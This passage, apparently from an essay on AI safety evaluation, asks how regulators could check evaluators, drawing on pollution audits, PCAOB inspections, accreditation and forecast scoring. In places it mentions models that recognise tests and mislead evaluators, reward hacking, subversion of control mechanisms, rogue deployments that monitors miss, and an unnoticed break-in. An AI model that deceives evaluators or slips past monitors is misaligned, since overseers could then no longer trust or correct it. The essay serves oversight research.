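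Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much the repeat visits achieved alone. Reported pollution rose when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests the bonuses helped. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeated readings.

An AI regulator could copy much of the Gujarat reform. Rechecking results would be easier, because a second team can test an identical copy of a model, whereas a plant's emissions can change in ten days. But Gujarat's auditors mostly knew how to measure pollution and had reasons not to do it properly, and the reform corrected those incentives. An honest AI evaluator with a weak test for deception would give the same wrong answer even if it were paid more.

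Paying evaluators from a central pool would change little for METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies. Random assignment might matter more, because developers now decide whom to invite back. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, fails to deal with the pressure this creates and that its employment check misses pending job offers. Under random assignment, a developer could no longer reward a favourable report with another invitation, though it could still offer someone a job.

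Repeating evaluations is better at exposing skipped work than missed dangers. If an evaluator cuts corners in five of 50 evaluations, a second team that repeats ten at random has a 69% chance of including at least one of the five. But only 1% of Evaluator B's clearances are false, so a second team that repeated 20 of them would have an 18% chance of including a false one, and it would then have to find the danger that B had missed.

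### What agreement between evaluators is worth

Brundage and colleagues suggest tracking how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Raw agreement is almost useless when danger is rare, since two evaluators who cleared everything would always agree. Statisticians therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

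A kappa of 0 means two evaluators agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. The table uses the 1,000 systems from the worked example, 20 of them dangerous, and again assumes no false alarms.

| Pair of evaluators | Same verdict | Kappa | Dangerous systems that both clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two As whose misses are independent | 99.6% | 0.90 | 0.2 on average |
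| Two Bs whose misses are independent | 99.0% | 0.49 | 5 |
| Two Bs who use the same methods and miss the same systems | 100% | 1.00 | 10 |

The pair in the last row agrees perfectly but misses half of the dangers. If two evaluators run the same public tests on the same model through the same interface, their agreement mainly shows that neither made a clerical mistake.

Agreement between evaluators is much stronger evidence of their reliability when their methods differ, for example when one reads transcripts of a model's behaviour and the other examines its internal workings. Even then, a model that recognises tests could mislead both evaluators.

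Disagreement is often more useful, because at least one of the evaluators must be wrong. If a second team had measured GPT-5.4 without checking for reward hacking, it would have estimated 13 hours where METR estimated 6, and somebody would have asked why. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, asks companies to admit several evaluation organisations and let them explain how their conclusions differ. Regulators should want those explanations even more than the conclusions themselves.

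### Inspecting the files

After the accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the files and question the staff. They check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, whatever later happened to the company.

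Inspecting audits produces results much faster than waiting for bankruptcies. The board found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in about 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures don't measure how many company accounts were wrong, because an auditor can do too little work on accounts that happen to be accurate, and the board deliberately picks many of the riskier audits. But poor work is far more common than visible failure, so inspectors can learn a lot about a firm from a few dozen files.

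There is some evidence that inspections also improve audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, comparing those the board could inspect with those in countries that kept its inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. This is weaker evidence than Gujarat's random draw, because countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways.

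Firms can also cheat on inspections. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million after senior staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. Some of them used the lists to improve the files beforehand. An AI inspectorate would therefore need to keep secret which files it plans to inspect, and copy the files as soon as an evaluator gives an assurance.

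Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, accredit evaluators, and have a second auditor redo some audits with equivalent access. It could also fine evaluators or withdraw their accreditation. A government would approve its standards, and several governments might appoint board members so that no single one controlled it. Brundage and colleagues also want many board members to come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

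Inspectors need a standard to compare the files with. Financial auditors have had decades to develop theirs, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. An inspector could still check basic matters, such as whether the evaluator ran the tests it reported or investigated results that didn't fit its conclusion, but would have more trouble deciding whether a test for deception was good enough.

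#### Assurance levels

The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would help an inspector decide what to expect from an audit.

| Level | Length | Main evidence | What it can't detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests through the model's ordinary interface, plus the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice; intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
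| 2, moderate | Months | Direct evidence, including internal records, repeated company tests and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Access to every system and all relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Checks on the hardware, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

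The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought existing practice had reached only the first level and that the top two were not yet feasible. They recommended the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic looks closer to the second level.

The levels also help to decide whether to blame an evaluator for a miss. An auditor at the first level takes most of what the company says at face value, so missing a hidden training run is hardly evidence of incompetence, but at the third level it would be. Brundage and colleagues also say that at the third level someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor, as happened in Gujarat.

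Nobody has measured what share of dangers an audit at each level finds. A $1 million audit presumably finds more dangers than a $300,000 one, but it might find twice as many or hardly any more. One way to find out would be to give teams at different levels the same models with planted flaws.

### Accrediting the evaluator

Accreditation is cheaper than inspecting individual evaluations. An official body checks an evaluator's staff and procedures, then lets it use a title or join a list. Several standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC could support this. ISO/IEC 17025 covers the competence of testing laboratories and requires them to compare their results with those of other laboratories where suitable comparisons exist. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify such organisations. A certificate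 under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a company has a system for managing AI risks, but not that any particular model is safe.

Singapore has planned an accreditation scheme specifically for AI testers. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reports that the AI Verify Foundation, part of the government's media and technology regulator, intended to launch its AI Tester Accreditation Programme in the third quarter of 2026. It is unclear whether the programme has accredited anyone yet. It would list firms able to test AI products in fields such as health care, finance and hiring. It follows a trial in which testers examined 30 applications from 14 sectors. That experience is much more relevant to testing whether a hospital's chatbot can be tricked into revealing data than to testing whether a frontier model would sabotage its developer.

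Official guidance for evaluators has a similar gap. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out best practice on behalf of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its advice is sensible, such as checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample and recording every change to a test. But it covers only automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents and of how a model is inclined to behave, and the interpretation of results. An accreditor who relied on this guidance alone could approve an evaluator without examining most of the skills that METR's assurances depend on.

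Gujarat's experience is also discouraging, because the auditors in the experiment misreported 29% of readings even though they were already accredited. The regulator certified each team, required degrees in subjects such as environmental engineering and chemistry, and renewed the certificates every two years. It could also strike off auditors who filed false reports.

Lam and colleagues (2018) compared about 3,300 American hospitals that private bodies had accredited with about 1,000 that state agencies inspected instead. They used records of more than four million patients aged 65 and over.

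| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the lower readmission rate for medical patients clearly favoured accreditation. The difference in deaths among medical patients did not meet the researchers' standard for significance, and patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher. Every hospital in the study had passed some kind of review, so the study couldn't compare accreditation with no checks at all. The results suggest that a regulator shouldn't expect a private accreditor's approval to identify the better evaluators.

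Accreditation can keep out an evaluator like C, which tests nothing, if the accreditor asks to see its tests. To tell A from B, the accreditor would have to measure their results, but most schemes mainly check staff and paperwork. The simplest improvement would be to require a proficiency test for accreditation.

### Scoring forecasts

Evaluators could also predict events that happen often enough to check. Besides judging whether a model might cause a catastrophe, an evaluator could give the probability that someone will publish a universal jailbreak for the model within 90 days, or that the model will pass a specific hacking test next quarter.

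The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is a standard way to grade such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In this invented example, an evaluator makes five forecasts about one model.

| Event | Forecast | Happened? | Squared error |
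|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody publishes a universal jailbreak within 90 days | 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| The model passes a named hacking test next quarter | 70% | Yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| The developer reports an unauthorised action within 90 days | 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| The model completes a 20-hour software task in another evaluator's tests | 40% | Yes | (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 |
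| The developer withdraws the model within 90 days | 10% | No | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

The errors add up to 0.54, so the Brier score is about 0.11. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25.

Evaluators minimize their expected error on this score by reporting the probability they believe. If they believe that an event has a 70% chance, saying 70% gives an expected error of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for exaggerating to 100% and 0.25 for hedging at 50%.

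Forecasts of common events reveal skill quickly. Suppose half of the events have a 20% chance of happening and half have an 80% chance. A skilled evaluator knows which are which and should score 0.16 on average, while an unskilled one says 50% each time and scores 0.25. By the usual standards, about 56 forecasts would be enough to tell them apart. Comparing A and B by their clearances took about 1,460 clearances from each.

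The regulator should choose the questions and put the same ones to every evaluator. Otherwise an evaluator could pick easy questions or use the tricks that let an ignorant forecaster pass a test it knows. She should also avoid asking about events that the evaluator can bring about. An evaluator that forecasts an 80% chance of a jailbreak could have its own staff find and publish one.

#### From common events to rare ones

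A good score on jailbreaks may be weak evidence of reliability on catastrophes. The Brier score is also a poor guide to rare events. If each event has a 1% chance, a forecaster who always says 1% has an expected error of 0.0099, and one who always says 0% has an expected error of 0.01. Distinguishing them reliably would take about 3,100 forecasts. The logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, gives the second forecaster an infinite penalty the first time such an event occurs, but this still requires waiting for the event.

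Evidence from forecasting tournaments is not encouraging either. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on ordinary questions, about long-term risks. The median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. When the institute later scored the questions settled by 2025, the two groups were about equally accurate, and it found no clear link between a person's accuracy and their view of extinction risk. Both groups had also underestimated how fast AI would improve. Accuracy on the settled questions therefore did not show which group's estimate of extinction risk to believe.

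Evaluators can be tested on their forecasts of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. For a model to sabotage its developer, it would have to attempt something harmful, and the monitors would have to miss it. An evaluator could forecast how many attempts the developer will find next quarter and what share of planted attempts the monitors will catch. An evaluator who is badly wrong about both deserves less trust about the overall risk. Even accurate forecasts, though, wouldn't test the evaluator's judgment of whether an attempt that got past the monitors would end in disaster.

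#### Questions that nobody will settle

Some questions never get an answer, such as whether OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused a serious incident. In 2021, Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for such questions. Two separate panels of good forecasters estimate the same probability, and each forecaster's score depends on how close they came to the other panel's median. If forecasters expect the other panel to be well informed and honest, their best strategy is to try to work out the true probability.

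Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that did have answers. People who knew they would be scored against another panel were about as accurate as people who knew they would be scored against the outcome.

A weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards agreement. Suppose a forecaster has found evidence of a 15% risk but expects the other panel, which hasn't seen it, to say 3%. She can expect a better score if she answers 3%. The method therefore discourages forecasters from reporting unusual dangers, which are what a regulator would most want to hear about. Both panels will also get excellent scores if they rely on the same mistaken assumption.

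### How to write an assurance that someone can check

All of these checks depend on what the evaluator states in its assurance. A second evaluator can't repeat an evaluation without knowing which version of the model the first one tested, and nobody can score a forecast that has no probability. Even an evaluator with complete access to a company can publish a verdict that nobody can test. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to ensure that evaluation results are useful, and its title is a warning against treating access as proof.

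Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim. In its example, a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This does not establish that the system reasons like an expert mathematician, which takes more than solving contest problems. Similarly, if a model passes every test for deception, the evaluator still has to explain why the result should hold outside those tests.

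Even people who want better audits write conclusions that are hard to check. Brundage and colleagues give "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks" as an example from their lowest level. Their full version properly states how long the evaluation lasted and what access the auditor had. But the conclusion would still be true if the system helped with such an attack a week later.

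An assurance that outsiders can check needs seven elements. The table shows how an evaluator might replace Anthropic's claim that "expected harm from known misalignment is low" with a more definite one. The model and all the figures are invented.

| Element | What the assurance says |
|---|---|
| System version | Model X, release 3, with the safeguards in use on 1 January 2027. The assurance lapses if the developer retrains the model or weakens the safeguards. |
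| Risk | The model enters an outside computer system without the owner's permission while doing a task for the developer's staff. |
| Threshold | One confirmed entry, even if it does no damage. |
| Period | 1 January to 31 March 2027. |
| Probability | 3%. |
| Access | The evaluator read 20,000 transcripts chosen at random and interviewed ten staff, but did not see the training data. |
| What would prove it wrong | A confirmed entry counts as the event. The estimate also assumes that monitors cover all internal use, so a single unmonitored deployment would disprove that assumption. |

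This covers only one kind of harm, and an evaluator would need several such assurances to replace the original claim. But each one will turn out to be right or wrong by April.

One break-in would not show that the 3% estimate was wrong, since events with a 3% chance sometimes happen. It would add an error of 0.94 to the evaluator's Brier score, and the regulator could judge the evaluator over many such forecasts. If the evaluator gave 3% to 50 unrelated systems and six of them broke into something, the regulator could be fairly sure that the estimates were too low, because that many break-ins would happen less than 1% of the time if they were right. But one counterexample would disprove the supporting assumption.

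The developer should have to search its records, and then someone other than the developer or the evaluator should decide whether the event happened. Otherwise an unnoticed break-in would count as a success, as the January incident at Anthropic did for seven months.

#### Apollo's claims

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applies Apollo's claim-based approach to "subversion", in which a model tries to undermine the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors. It lists four claims that a developer should be able to make confidently if it is to continue safely:

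- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
- The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

The claim about internal use is the easiest to disprove, because one attempt would be enough. The claim about detection is also testable, since an evaluator can plant examples of subversive reasoning and count how many the monitors catch. The claim about evaluations is weaker, because if the model misbehaved later, the developer could still truthfully say that its evaluations had suggested it wouldn't.

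monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, apply the same approach to the systems that watch a company's AI agents. One of their six claims is that monitors cover every internal use of the models, and another is that they would detect a rogue deployment if one occurred. An evaluator could disprove the first by finding one group of agents that nobody was monitoring.

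These claims are much more specific than "the risk is low", but some are too absolute. A developer can't honestly promise that its monitors would always detect subversion, but it could claim that they catch at least 95% of attempts of a certain kind. If an evaluator planted 59 such attempts and the monitors caught them all, the result would support the claim at the usual 95% confidence level, at least for attempts that resemble the planted ones.

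#### The cost of being specific

Evaluators have understandable reasons to avoid numbers. A figure such as 3% can sound more precise than the evidence justifies, and a definite forecast gives critics and lawyers something to attack. But calling a risk "low" doesn't remove the uncertainty, and readers can't tell whether it means one in a hundred or one in a million. Evaluators could give a range with the figure and explain how they chose it. Regulators could help by promising not to penalise an evaluator for a single bad forecast.

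An evaluator that reviews a developer's vague claims can still add its own forecasts. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators working inside companies publish detailed reports at least once a quarter. An evaluator that included ten forecasts of the common kind in each quarterly report would reach 56 forecasts in about a year and a half.
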